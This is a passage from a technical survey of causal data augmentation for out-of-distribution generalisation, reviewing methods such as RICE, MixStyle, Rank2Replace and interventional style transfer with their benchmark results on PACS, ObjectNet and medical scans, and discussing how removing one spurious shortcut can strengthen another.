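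Ilse and colleagues tested this on three image datasets. Rotated MNIST contains handwritten digits turned by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, and PACS contains seven kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. In both, they trained on three of the domains and tested on the fourth, then averaged over the four choices. The third was Colored MNIST. Test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Chosen edits | ERM | All ten edits | Chosen edits only |
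|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7 | 70.5 | 95.9 |
| Colored MNIST | Hue, translation | 17.1 | 65.4 | 74.1 |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 58.8 | 74.9 |

The score on Colored MNIST is close to the 75% possible without colour. On PACS, most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. The best competing method averaged 73.4% on PACS. All the PACS results used AlexNet, which was already an old network at the time.

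Using all ten edits was worse than using none on two of the three datasets. Ilse and colleagues found that random rotation alone sharply reduced performance on PACS, probably because people and animals in pictures are usually upright and the model had relied on this. A rotated dog is still a dog, so checking that an edit preserves the label isn't enough.

The selection was convincing only on Rotated MNIST, where rotation lowered domain accuracy to 64.7% and every other edit left it above 88%. The same test could also be used to choose the strength of the edit. With training angles of 30°, 60° and 90°, random rotations of up to 15° in either direction left domain accuracy at 92.6%, while rotations through the full circle lowered it to 51.7%.

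On Colored MNIST, a domain classifier has little to detect because the two training sets differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, 80% or 90% of the time. After the random label flips, colour matches the digit's original class in 65% of one set and 70% of the other, so even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. The measured accuracies for all ten edits were between 50.0% and 50.4%, and hue beat contrast by about 0.15 points.

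On PACS, domain accuracy was between 96% and 97% under every edit, so each chosen edit, applied alone, left the domain almost fully recognisable. The large gain on sketches therefore seems to come from a partial intervention. Rotation missed the cut-off by 0.13 points, so slightly different runs could have selected it, although it is known to do serious harm.

A simulation in the same paper supports the view that partial interventions can help. The data had five features caused by the domain and five caused by the label, and the augmentation added random noise to some of them. Adding noise to all five domain features gave the same error as using only the label features. Adding noise to at least three domain features still gave lower error than ERM, even when some label features also received noise.

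A deeper problem is that the algorithm can favour edits that hide the animal. Cows usually stand on pastures and camels in deserts, so even if an edit randomises the background perfectly, guessing the original landscape from the animal is right 82% of the time. Hiding the animal as well would reduce this to 50%, so the algorithm would select that edit instead. Ilse and colleagues guard against the extreme case by limiting the edits so that none destroys all the information in the image.

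One could also check that the label remains predictable in the training domains, but good edits can make it less predictable too. In the running example, repainting the figures lowers label accuracy in those domains from 90% to 75%. The algorithm also can't show whether the edits cover every feature that the domain causes, because in practice nobody knows what the domain accuracy should be after a perfect intervention. Here it is 82%, not 50%. A camera artefact that none of the ten edits affects would remain in the images.

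### How many transformations are enough

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, avoid part of this problem by assuming that somebody knows some edits that are safe. They then ask how many such edits a model needs. Their theory starts from the equation

*Y* = *m*(*g*(*X*), *η*)

where *g*(*X*) is the causal feature of the input, such as the shape of a digit, *η* is noise independent of that feature, and *m* is an unknown function. All three stay the same in every domain. The rest of the input may be correlated with the causal feature or with the noise, and these correlations can change. A causal invariant transformation *T* is one that leaves the causal feature alone, so that *g*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*) for every input.

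Consider the models that give the same output for *x* and *T*(*x*) under every such transformation. Wang and colleagues prove that whichever of these has the lowest average loss in a single domain also has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all domains that obey the equation. No model can do better in the worst case, because some of these domains have noise that is independent of the whole input. In those domains only *g*(*X*) is informative, and using any other feature is useless or harmful.

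A subset of the transformations is enough for training if it can connect any two inputs with the same causal feature through a finite chain. Wang and colleagues call this a causal essential set. If the model's output stays the same at every step of the chain, it is the same for both inputs. A one-degree rotation is enough to cover all 360 whole-degree rotations, for example, because repeating it produces each of them.

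In the running example, swapping red and green is an essential set on its own. A model whose predictions don't change under the swap can use only shape, and the best such model is 75% accurate. This augmentation needs only one training domain, whereas invariant risk minimisation needed two. If some figures were blue, the red-green swap would no longer be enough, because the model's predictions could still depend on whether a figure was blue. A single transformation that turned red into green, green into blue and blue into red would be enough.

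The guarantee does not extend to domains where the relation between *g*(*X*) and the label changes. When the label causes the image, a shift in label frequencies changes this relation, as the earlier comparison of causal and anticausal prediction showed.

Wang and colleagues' method, RICE, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each example, the penalty is proportional to the largest difference between the model's output for *x* and its output for any available *T*(*x*). Ordinary augmentation, by contrast, only trains the model to predict the right label for each version separately.

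The first test of RICE used a task where the transformations are known exactly. The input was a pair of points, and the target was the area of the triangle they form with the origin, plus noise correlated with the triangle's orientation. Five transformations, including rotating and mirroring the triangle, left the area unchanged. ERM was the most accurate method when the correlation in the test data was similar to that in the training data, but the least accurate when it was reversed. RICE had nearly the same error throughout.

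A second test used a harder form of coloured digits, in which each of the ten digits had its own two foreground and two background colours in training and random colours in the test. Each image's transformed version was its greyscale original. RICE reached 96.9%, compared with 13.3% for ERM and 28.1% for the best competing method. All of them trained on both the coloured and the greyscale images, but only RICE used the information about which greyscale image belonged to which coloured one. This gave RICE an advantage, because the pairing shows directly that colour does not matter.

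No exact transformation is available for PACS, so Wang and colleagues trained CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate images from one style to another without matched pairs. Using a newer and deeper network than Ilse and colleagues did, their method raised average accuracy from 85.5% to 88.4% and accuracy on the worst style from 79.3% to 84.3%. ERM trained on the same generated images averaged 85.7%, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. On VLCS, a set of four photograph collections, their method raised the average from 77.5% to 79.3%. The competing methods' scores come from an earlier study.

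The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because a learned translation may alter the object as well as the style, and some of the generated images were blurred. RICE also beat ERM when the labelled training images came from only one domain, but CycleGAN had already learned from images in other styles.

### Content, style and the choice of edits

In self-supervised learning, a network called an encoder learns to turn each image into a list of numbers before it sees any labels. Training makes the lists for two edited versions of the same image similar, so the edits determine which features the encoder keeps. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out when this training recovers the features that the edits leave unchanged.

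In one causal model of augmentation, an image is *x* = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is the content and *s* the style. An edited version is *x*′ = *f*(*c*, *s*′), which keeps the content and changes part of the style. Content may influence style, as when an animal's species affects the colour of its coat, but not the reverse. Each edited image is then a counterfactual example, showing what the image would have been with a different style and everything else equal.

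The encoder *e* minimises

E‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖² − H(*e*(*x*))

The first term penalises any part of the output that changes with the style. A constant output would make the first term zero, so the second term rewards entropy, which is high when outputs are spread evenly over their range. Together, the terms favour an output that varies as much as possible between images but not between versions of one image.

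von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the best encoder captures all of the content and no separate information about the style. Their main assumptions are:

- The function *f* is smooth and reversible, so different combinations of content and style never give the same image.
- Content and style are continuous, and practically every combination of their values can occur.
- The edits never change the content, and each style variable has some chance of moving to any value near its current one.
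- The encoder's output has exactly as many dimensions as the content.

The proof also requires unlimited data and perfect optimisation. An output with too few dimensions holds only a mixture of the content, and one with too many also includes some style.

The encoder's output can still contain information about style under the theorem. In simulations with five content and five style variables, a second model recovered almost all the variation in content from that output (R² of 0.98 or more). It recovered only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when style depended on content. In the dependent case, content itself helps to predict style, just as shape helps to predict colour in the running example.

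An experiment with rendered three-dimensional objects came close to a direct test of equivariance. von Kügelgen and colleagues either edited the finished images or changed the scene before rendering, and then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from the encoder's output. A score of 1 is perfect:

| What varied | Finished image edited | Scene changed before rendering |
|---|---|---|
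| Colours | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Position (by cropping the image) | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Colours and rotation | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Colours and position | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Changing the scene always preserved the object's identity, but among the image edits, only cropping combined with colour distortion did. This is partly because the edits did not match the changes they were supposed to imitate. Rotating an image also moves any off-centre object. Colour distortion produces rich combinations of colours, while the renderer varied only the hue. The encoder can pick up new regularities like these instead of the object's identity.

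The theorem also does not establish whether the content is worth keeping. Edits that swap red and green make shape the content and colour the style, but edits that distort shapes and keep colours do the reverse, so a successful encoder then discards shape. von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that this matters particularly in medical imaging. For instance, a crop that removes a small lesion would make the lesion part of the style.

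### Edits as instruments

Economists and epidemiologists have long used instrumental variables to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders. An instrumental variable affects the input, affects the outcome only through the input, and is independent of the hidden confounders. For example, if a clinic sends gym vouchers to randomly chosen patients, the vouchers can help estimate the effect of exercise on health, because they change how much patients exercise without otherwise affecting their health. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, argue that random edits are similar to instruments.

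In their model, the input *X* causes the outcome *Y*, and a hidden confounder *C* affects both:

*Y* = *f*(*X*) + *ε*(*C*) + noise

The aim is to learn *f*, the causal effect, without also learning the influence of *C*. An edit is outcome-invariant if it does not change the value of *f*. The recorded outcome is then the one that would have occurred if the edit had been part of the process that produced *X*. Training on edited inputs is therefore equivalent to training on data from a soft intervention, which changes how *X* arises without fully removing the influence of its causes.

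A small example shows the effect. Let *X*₁ and *C* be independent with variance 1, let *X*₂ be *C* plus noise of variance 1, and let *Y* = *X*₁ + *C*. Only *X*₁ causes the outcome, but least squares predicts *Y* as *X*₁ + ½*X*₂, because *X*₂ is informative about the hidden *C*. The edit adds random noise of variance *v* to *X*₂, which leaves the outcome unchanged. The weight on *X*₂ then falls to

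1 / (2 + *v*)

or ¼ when *v* = 2. Adding noise to a third input unrelated to *C* would not change this weight at all.

Akbar and colleagues prove both points for linear models with normally distributed variables and unlimited data. Training with outcome-invariant edits never increases the confounding bias, and it reduces the bias unless the edits change the inputs only in directions unrelated to the confounding. In this setting, the edits therefore help only if they also change a spurious feature.

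The random parameter of an edit, such as an angle of rotation, resembles an instrument because it affects the input and is independent of the confounder. But by design it has no effect on the outcome, so the usual instrumental method has nothing to learn from. In the small example, it would drive the weight on *X*₂ to zero but leave the weight on *X*₁ undetermined. Akbar and colleagues therefore add the ordinary loss with a weight *α*. Writing *G* for the random parameter, *GX* for the edited input and *h* for the model, they minimise

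E[(*Y* − E[*h*(*GX*) | *G*])²] + *α* E[(*Y* − *h*(*GX*))²]

This keeps the weight on *X*₁ at 1 and changes the weight on *X*₂ to 1 / (2 + *v*(1 + 1/*α*)). With *v* = 2 and *α* = ¼, the weight on *X*₂ is 1/12, the same as if the noise had a variance of 10. Akbar and colleagues show that, in general, the method protects against the worst edit within a range that grows as *α* shrinks, and that its bias is never larger than that of ordinary training on the edited data.

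They compared the methods in three experiments, keeping the amount of training data fixed so that extra examples could not explain the gains. In all three, edits improved on ERM and the combined loss improved on edits alone. The evidence is weaker than this suggests:

- In a simulation with 32 inputs, the edits added noise in all 31 directions that don't affect the outcome. Anyone who knew these directions would already know *f* except for its scale and sign.
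- In a physical experiment, a small image on a screen affected the voltage of a light sensor, while hidden lights disturbed both the recorded image and the sensor. The edits added noise to the pixels. The pixels do affect the voltage, so these edits were not strictly outcome-invariant.
- On Colored MNIST, small changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position helped considerably, and the combined loss did about as well as the best competing methods or slightly better.

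Akbar and colleagues suggest using every available outcome-invariant edit in the hope that some will alter spurious features. This conflicts with the results on PACS, where using all ten edits lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 58.8%. The theorem compares linear models by their distance from *f*, but a network tested on mostly upright animals can lose accuracy if it stops using a cue that *f* does not need.

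The direction of causation matters even more. In the cow-and-camel model, no edit to a photograph changes which animal stood in front of the camera, so every edit is outcome-invariant, even one that paints over the animal, and *f* is a constant. Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that the causal effect is trivial in such settings. Their condition is useful for sensor readings or treatments, but anticausal image problems need the stricter condition of Ilse and colleagues, which requires augmentations to leave the effects of the label unchanged.

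### Limiting the strength of the intervention

Removing a spurious feature completely is not always the best choice. In the small example, suppose that *X*₂ receives extra noise in use. The table gives the mean squared error for different amounts of this noise:

| Weight on *X*₂ | No extra noise | Variance 2 | Variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (ERM) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| ¼ (trained with noise of variance 2) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
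| 0 (causal effect only) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the disturbance is moderate, the intermediate model beats both extremes. The causal model is best only when the disturbance is large.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this trade-off adjustable. It uses a recorded variable called an anchor, such as the hospital that supplied each record. According to *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), the method minimises the worst-case error over shifts that resemble the differences already in the training data but are larger, with their size set by a number *γ*. Unlike an instrument, an anchor may affect the outcome or the hidden confounders directly.

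For linear models with centred data, ordinary least squares on modified data gives the same result. The modification adds √*γ* − 1 times the group average to each example's inputs and target. With *γ* = 1, nothing changes. With *γ* = 4, two hospitals whose average blood-test results lie one unit above and below the overall mean move to two units above and below it, so the model is fitted to differences between hospitals twice as large as those observed. This multiplies the penalty on each hospital's squared average error by four and leaves the penalty on variation in error within hospitals unchanged. The factor 1 + 1/*α* in the method of Akbar and colleagues plays the same role as *γ*.

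*Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) uses this to generate training examples for regression. It groups the data with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, draws *γ* from a uniform distribution, and moves the examples towards or away from the centre of their cluster by an amount that depends on *γ*. Each new example is therefore a mixture of several old ones, whereas mixup combines only two. The method matched or beat other augmentation methods for regression on simulated and real data, although some improvements were marginal, and the paper reports no case where it made results worse.

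The method was most effective when data were scarce, which suggests that some of the benefit is ordinary protection against overfitting. The clusters may not match hospitals, years or any other real source of change. K-means groups examples that look alike, so two clusters may differ as much in their stable features as in their nuisance features. If they do, the method bounds the strength of an intervention that nobody expects to happen.

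## Simulated interventions on images and medical scans

The cleanest way to intervene on an image is to change the scene in a simulator before rendering it. Domain randomisation does this to train vision systems for robots. For every training image, the simulator randomly chooses new textures, lighting, camera positions and clutter. It also records the target object's position, so the label is always right. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

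Because the random changes come before rendering, these images meet the equivariance condition of Ilse and colleagues by construction. But the simulator randomises only what its designers thought to vary, and few tasks have a simulator. *Causality-inspired Single-source Domain Generalization for Medical Image Segmentation* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a method that generates brain scans of random contrast from a model of the brain. It notes that most medical applications lack such a model, and that existing models are often too simple. The alternatives below start from recorded images, so they must change the nuisance feature without access to the scene.

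### Mixing the style of two images

Each layer of an image network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly a pattern appears at each place. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of a map describe how strong the pattern is overall, but not where it occurs. MixStyle treats these two numbers as the style of the image. It standardises each map *z* and then gives it a blend of its own statistics and those of another image's map *z*′:

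*σ*_mix × (*z* − *μ*(*z*)) / *σ*(*z*) + *μ*_mix

*σ*_mix = λ*σ*(*z*) + (1 − λ)*σ*(*z*′)

*μ*_mix = λ*μ*(*z*) + (1 − λ)*μ*(*z*′)

The arrangement of the pattern and the label stay the same.

Other methods mix styles using the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Replacing some of the amplitudes with those of another image changes colours and textures but mostly preserves outlines, which depend on the phases. CIRL, a method from 2022, uses this replacement as its intervention.

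Mixing styles is only a partial intervention. Suppose that the style statistics in the running example capture colour exactly, and that each image is mixed with a random partner. The blended colour is λ*c*₁ + (1 − λ)*c*₂, while the label remains *y*₁. With the Beta(2, 2) weights used earlier, the covariance between colour and label falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the variance of colour from 1 to 0.6. Their correlation is then 0.4 / √0.6 = 0.52, still slightly above shape's correlation of 0.50. Taking the whole style from the partner would reduce the correlation between colour and label to 0.

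Another problem is that style can contain information about the class, as a zebra's stripes do. *Mixstyle-Entropy* criticises MixStyle and CIRL for ignoring this and proposes InPer, which computes the entropy of the network's class prediction at each location in an image. High entropy means the location reveals little about the class, so InPer takes the partner image's style from the patch with the highest entropy. In some training steps, it instead strengthens the style of the image's own lowest-entropy patch.

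InPer also changes how the model makes predictions at test time. It perturbs the style of each test image and discards the image if its predicted probabilities change too much. It uses the remaining images to update an average representation of each class, and assigns new images to the class with the most similar average.

The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 trained on three image styles and tested on the fourth. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of object, shown in artworks, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.

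| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Random mixup | 78.5 | 64.6 |
| MixStyle | 82.8 | 65.5 |
| CIRL | 86.3 | 67.1 |
| InPer, training step only | 86.7 | 69.1 |
| InPer | 88.5 | 70.5 |

On PACS, InPer's lead over CIRL comes mostly from the adjustments during testing. The training step alone is 0.4 points ahead, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. On Office-Home, the training step accounts for 2.0 points of the 3.4-point lead. The training step also helped a model trained on video game scenes to label the pixels of real German streets. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 42.6%, compared with 38.7% for MixStyle and 36.0% for ordinary training.

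InPer's choice of patches has the same weakness as the graph methods. A patch of pasture that the model strongly associates with "cow" has low entropy, so InPer would treat it as part of the animal. The method can avoid borrowing class information from another image, but it relies on the model's own predictions to identify class information.

In *Causality-inspired Latent Feature Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2024) intervene only on the network's features. They argue that no list of image edits can cover every possible nuisance change. In one of their examples, a model trained with five kinds of edit misclassifies a house, while a model trained with 16 kinds classifies it correctly but relies on the trees around it.

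Their method divides the features into two halves, training one to predict the label and the other to give every label equal probability. A learned augmentation then changes the uninformative half as much as possible and the informative half as little as possible. However, trees predict houses in the training data, so this objective alone would put the tree features in the informative half and protect them from the intervention.

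### Generating images with a new background or viewpoint

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. Adding these images to the training data does not remove a spurious correlation, because the GAN has learned the correlation too. If most of the ladles in its training photographs are in somebody's hand, most of the ladles it generates will be too.

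Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, therefore steer the GAN. They use BigGAN, which takes a class label as well as random numbers, and proceed as follows:

1. Find the 60 directions in which the GAN's internal features vary most. Many of these correspond to changes of viewpoint, background or scene.
2. Generate an image of a chosen class, then move its features a random distance along one of the directions.
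3. Add the new image to the training data with the label of the chosen class.

The directions and distances do not depend on the class, so the changes they produce are unrelated to the label. The method assumes that a step in any of these directions leaves the object recognisable. In a second version, Mao and colleagues also transfer the style of the generated images to real photographs. They had tried to steer each photograph directly by finding the random numbers that would reproduce it, but the reconstructions were too inaccurate.

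Their main test was ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show household objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. The models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, with routine rotations and colour changes. Accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 24.4 | 37.4 |
| ImageNet with random mixup | 24.1 | 38.6 |
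| ImageNet and unsteered GAN images | 23.7 | 36.4 |
| ImageNet and steered GAN images | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| Steered GAN images and style transfer | 27.0 | 39.4 |

Mao and colleagues report a gain of over 9 points for ResNet-152, but this compares 39.4% with a published score of 30.0% for a model trained without the rotations and colour changes. When both models use the same routine augmentation, the gain is 2.0 points. Even this may overstate the benefit, because the augmented ResNet-152 models started from the ImageNet-only model and trained for 40 more passes through the data. For the ResNet-18 models, which all trained for the same number of passes, the gain was 2.6 points.

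Adding the unsteered images made both networks slightly worse, so the benefit of the steered images does not come from having more pictures. In another test, with only generated images for training, steering raised accuracy on real ImageNet photographs from 42.7% to 45.1%.

The gains were larger on ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to ordinary photographs. Steering reduced the error of ResNet-18 from 87.2 to 74.7, on a scale where an older network, AlexNet, scores 100. The error on pixelated images fell from 85.5 to 59.8. Pixelation has little to do with viewpoint or background, so the steered images seem to vary in other ways too.

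Mao and colleagues also prove bounds on the causal effect of an image on its label when the intervention is imperfect. The bounds are 1 − P(*x* | *z*) apart, where P(*x* | *z*) is the probability of the image *x* under the intervention *z*. This probability is tiny for any one image, so the bounds allow almost any value of the effect. The probability was more useful for tuning the intervention, because classifiers became more accurate when changes in the intervention's strength raised the probability.

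Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, control the factors more explicitly. They train separate generators for an object's shape, its texture and the background, each with its own class label. Combining the generators' outputs can give an image with the shape of one animal, the texture of another and the usual background of a third. A classifier with separate outputs for the three factors can then learn which label belongs to which factor. Sauer and Geiger chose this division by hand, so it does not depend on which factor best predicts the label, but it works poorly for classes that differ mainly in texture.

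With text-to-image models, a user can describe the new setting in words instead of searching for directions. In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024) used these models to simulate interventions on the conditions in which a picture was taken. They varied the prompts, how the original image guided the new one, and how they filtered the results. Every configuration substantially outperformed earlier augmentation methods, both for training on a single domain and for reducing reliance on spurious features.

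These comparisons do not separate the effect of the intervention from the effect of the generator's training data. A text-to-image model was trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings, so a classifier that trains on photographs and generated sketches has indirectly learned from real sketches. This helps in practice, but it means the test domain is not entirely unseen.

### Replacing the less relevant parts of an image

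Feng, Liao and Lin (2026), in *Rank2Replace*, use a large model to decide what to keep. Their method recombines parts of images, as PatchMix does, but gives the result a single label:

1. A pretrained network divides each image into seven regions, called slots, and describes each with a list of numbers.
2. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, ranks the slots by their relevance to the task. It receives a written description of the task but not the image's label.
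3. Training keeps the top-ranked slot and replaces the other six with the slots of the same rank from a random image.
4. A small network learns to predict the original label from the new combination.

Feng and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in different settings. The vision-language model was Qwen3-VL-8B. All the small networks in the table used the same fixed slot descriptions, and the figures are averages over the four datasets, in percent:

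| Method | Average-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on unranked slots | 71.7 | 47.8 |
| Ordinary training on ranked slots | 76.0 | 55.5 |
| Replacement with a random ranking | 62.2 | 36.1 |
| Removing low-ranked slots | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Rank2Replace | 80.4 | 65.3 |
| Rank2Replace with invariant risk minimisation | 82.0 | 72.7 |
| Asking the vision-language model directly | 80.1 | 63.7 |

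With a random ranking, replacement often removes the object and keeps its label. This reduced worst-group accuracy by 11.6 points compared with no augmentation, so the same operation can help or harm depending on which slots it replaces. Of 180 hand-annotated training images, 161 had a slot with clear evidence of the class, and the model ranked such a slot first in 154 of those 161.

Much of the improvement comes from knowing which slot matters. Deleting the low-ranked slots gave a worst-group score only 2.9 points below that of Rank2Replace. The small network also performs about as well as the vision-language model that ranked its training data, which suggests the method mainly transfers the larger model's knowledge.

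The standard version of Rank2Replace needs the ranking at test time as well as in training. Feng and colleagues also tested small networks whose output doesn't depend on the order of the slots, so they need no ranking after training. For one of these networks, the augmentation raised worst-group accuracy from 54.1% to 65.5%. This is the clearest evidence that the replacement itself helps, because the test inputs were the same with and without the augmentation. The network took 2.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 135 for the vision-language model.

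On CelebA, Rank2Replace had a worst-group accuracy of 60.9%, while the best alternative, retraining only the network's last layer on balanced groups, reached 84.1%. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the nuisance feature is gender. One likely reason for the gap is that a slot containing the hair may also show part of the face, in which case keeping the slot keeps the correlation between hair colour and gender.

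### Random appearances for medical scans

In medical segmentation, a model outlines an organ in a scan. The outline depends on the patient's anatomy, while the brightness and texture of the tissue also depend on the scanner. Ouyang and colleagues assume that only the appearance changes between domains, not the anatomy. Their method needs training data from only one source.

Ouyang and colleagues change each scan's appearance by passing it through a small convolutional network whose random weights are redrawn at every training step. The network has four layers and does not reduce the resolution, so it changes brightness and texture but preserves shapes. They then blend its output with the original scan in random proportions and rescale the result to the original overall intensity.

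This leaves another spurious correlation. One scanner determines how every tissue in a scan looks, so a model can use the brightness of a neighbouring organ to help find the liver. A different scanner may change the appearance of the two organs differently. The random network cannot vary them independently because it applies the same transformation everywhere, so tissues that look alike beforehand also look alike afterwards.

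Ideally, the training would give each organ its own random appearance. But most of the surrounding objects have no outlines in the data, and changing the labelled organ alone would make it stand out unnaturally. Ouyang and colleagues instead create two random versions of the same scan, *g*₁(*x*) and *g*₂(*x*), and blend them with a smooth random map *b*, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

*b* × *g*₁(*x*) + (1 − *b*) × *g*₂(*x*)

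Distant parts of the scan then receive different transformations. A second blend swaps *b* and 1 − *b*, and training penalises the model if its predictions for the two blends differ.

They tested the method on three tasks:

- Outlining the liver, kidneys and spleen in MRI scans after training on CT scans.
- Outlining parts of the heart in one type of MRI scan after training on another.
- Outlining the prostate in MRI scans from five centres after training on scans from a sixth, repeated for each of the six centres.

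The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary training already included changes to brightness, contrast and noise. Cutout hides random patches of an image, and RandConv applies a single random linear filter.

| Method | Abdomen | Heart | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.3 | 76.0 | 56.6 |
| MixStyle | 77.8 | 75.2 | 57.1 |
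| Cutout | 80.1 | 78.9 | 66.6 |
| RandConv | 80.7 | 83.7 | 57.7 |
| Random networks only | 86.0 | 83.8 | 65.1 |
| Random networks and blending | 86.3 | 85.0 | 70.4 |
| Training in the target domain | 90.9 | 88.2 | 86.2 |

The full method narrowed the gap between ordinary training and training in the target domain by about two thirds for the abdomen, three quarters for the heart and just under half for the prostate. Blending contributed 5.3 points on the prostate but only 0.3 on the abdomen, so the correlation between neighbouring tissues seems to matter much more in some tasks than in others. The gain in robustness came with a loss of about 2 points on new CT scans from the source domain and about 1 point on prostate scans.

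The strength of the random changes also matters. With blending switched off, increasing the number of layers from 4 to 16 lowered the abdominal score from 86.0 to 79.2. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on the target MRI scans, which a hospital with a single source of data would not have. They acknowledge that choosing such settings still takes trial and error.

They also tried a map made of small regions that follow the edges in the scan, which reduced the prostate score from 70.4 to 66.5. They argue that the regions often coincide with an organ, so the edit leaves a visible outline that the model can use as a shortcut. However, the same map raised the heart score from 85.0 to 86.0, so these outlines explain at most part of the drop.

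### Moving cells to another batch

Biologists usually photograph cells under a microscope in batches, and differences between batches in reagents, plates or imaging affect the images. Often each batch contains only some of the diseases or drugs under study, so a model can identify the batch and use it to predict the condition. Resampling cannot fully solve this, because a drug that appears in only one batch has no images from other batches to sample more often.

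*Out of Distribution Generalization via Interventional Style Transfer in Single-Cell Microscopy* (Pernice, Doron and colleagues, 2023) fills these gaps with generated images. Its method, IST, trains a generator to redraw each cell as if it had come from another batch. It then pairs conditions and batches at random and trains a classifier on the resulting images.

The generator must change the batch without changing the biology. Direct connections from the original image to the generator help it preserve fine detail. The training loss also penalises large changes to pixels, failure to recover the original image when the style is changed back, and any change in the condition that an existing classifier predicts. The last penalty is an imperfect safeguard because the classifier may itself rely on the batch.

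Pernice and colleagues tested IST on two datasets. GRID contains 17,030 images of skin cells from 19 patients with eight inherited diseases and from healthy people. LINCS-SC contains 200,000 images of lung cancer cells treated with 101 compounds. The test data were increasingly distant from the training data: a new section of a familiar plate, a new plate, and a complete repetition of the experiment. The table gives macro F1, the average across conditions of a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

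| Method | GRID: new section | GRID: new plate | GRID: new experiment | LINCS-SC: new plate | LINCS-SC: new experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.188 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.419 | 0.041 |
| Removing batch information from features | 0.190 | 0.138 | 0.126 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| MixStyle | 0.108 | – | – | 0.425 | 0.045 |
| StarGANv2 | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.098 | – | – |
| IST | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.367 | 0.702 | 0.314 |

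Ordinary training scored 0.55 on held-out GRID images from familiar batches, so a standard test would not have revealed the failure. IST improved every score by a wide margin, but it also restyles the test images to match a familiar batch, so the scores in the table reflect both the augmented training and this restyling.

StarGANv2, a general-purpose style-transfer network, produced convincing images but added and altered structures inside the cells. These edits changed the label, and a classifier trained on the images scored only 0.20 even on familiar batches.

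MixStyle failed here even when Pernice and colleagues let it learn the styles of the test batches, although they reproduced its published gains on PACS. It also made almost no difference to performance on the scans that Ouyang and colleagues studied. The mean and standard deviation of a feature map seem to describe the difference between a photograph and a cartoon better than the difference between two scanners or two plates.

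### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

All these methods change some nuisance features and leave others alone, which can make a model less reliable. Suppose the images in the running example also have a small mark, such as a watermark, that agrees with the label in 85% of the training images. Shape agrees in 75% and colour in 90%, as before, and among images with the same label, the three features vary independently.

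The most accurate rule on the original data is now a majority vote of the three features. Once random repainting makes colour useless, only the mark and the shape remain, and the best rule always follows the mark. The table shows the accuracy of each rule when colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images in use, when the mark agrees in only 15%, or both:

| What changes in use | Original images | Colour randomised | Colour and mark randomised |
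|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 85% | 75% |
| Colour | 67% | 85% | 75% |
| Mark | 72% | 15% | 75% |
| Both | 18% | 15% | 75% |

Randomising colour fully protects the model against a change in colour. But if only the mark changes, its accuracy falls to 15%, whereas a model trained on the original images would still reach 72%. Although colour was a spurious feature, it kept the model from relying on the mark alone.

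*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this effect in trained networks and named it after the arcade game. In UrbanCars, one of the paper's datasets, a model must distinguish city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object next to the car predict the answer in training. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one of these cues often increased its reliance on the other. A benchmark with a single known nuisance feature, such as Waterbirds, cannot reveal this trade-off.

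Later work treats the problem as unsolved. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcut, not that it uses relevant features. *MiMu* (2025) addresses several shortcuts at once but says the effect of their interactions is unknown. It suggests that adding a weak shortcut to a strong one may reduce a model's reliance on the strong one, as the mark does in the example above. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) argues that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that the field still lacks a theory of when partial coverage backfires.

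### Deciding what to leave unchanged

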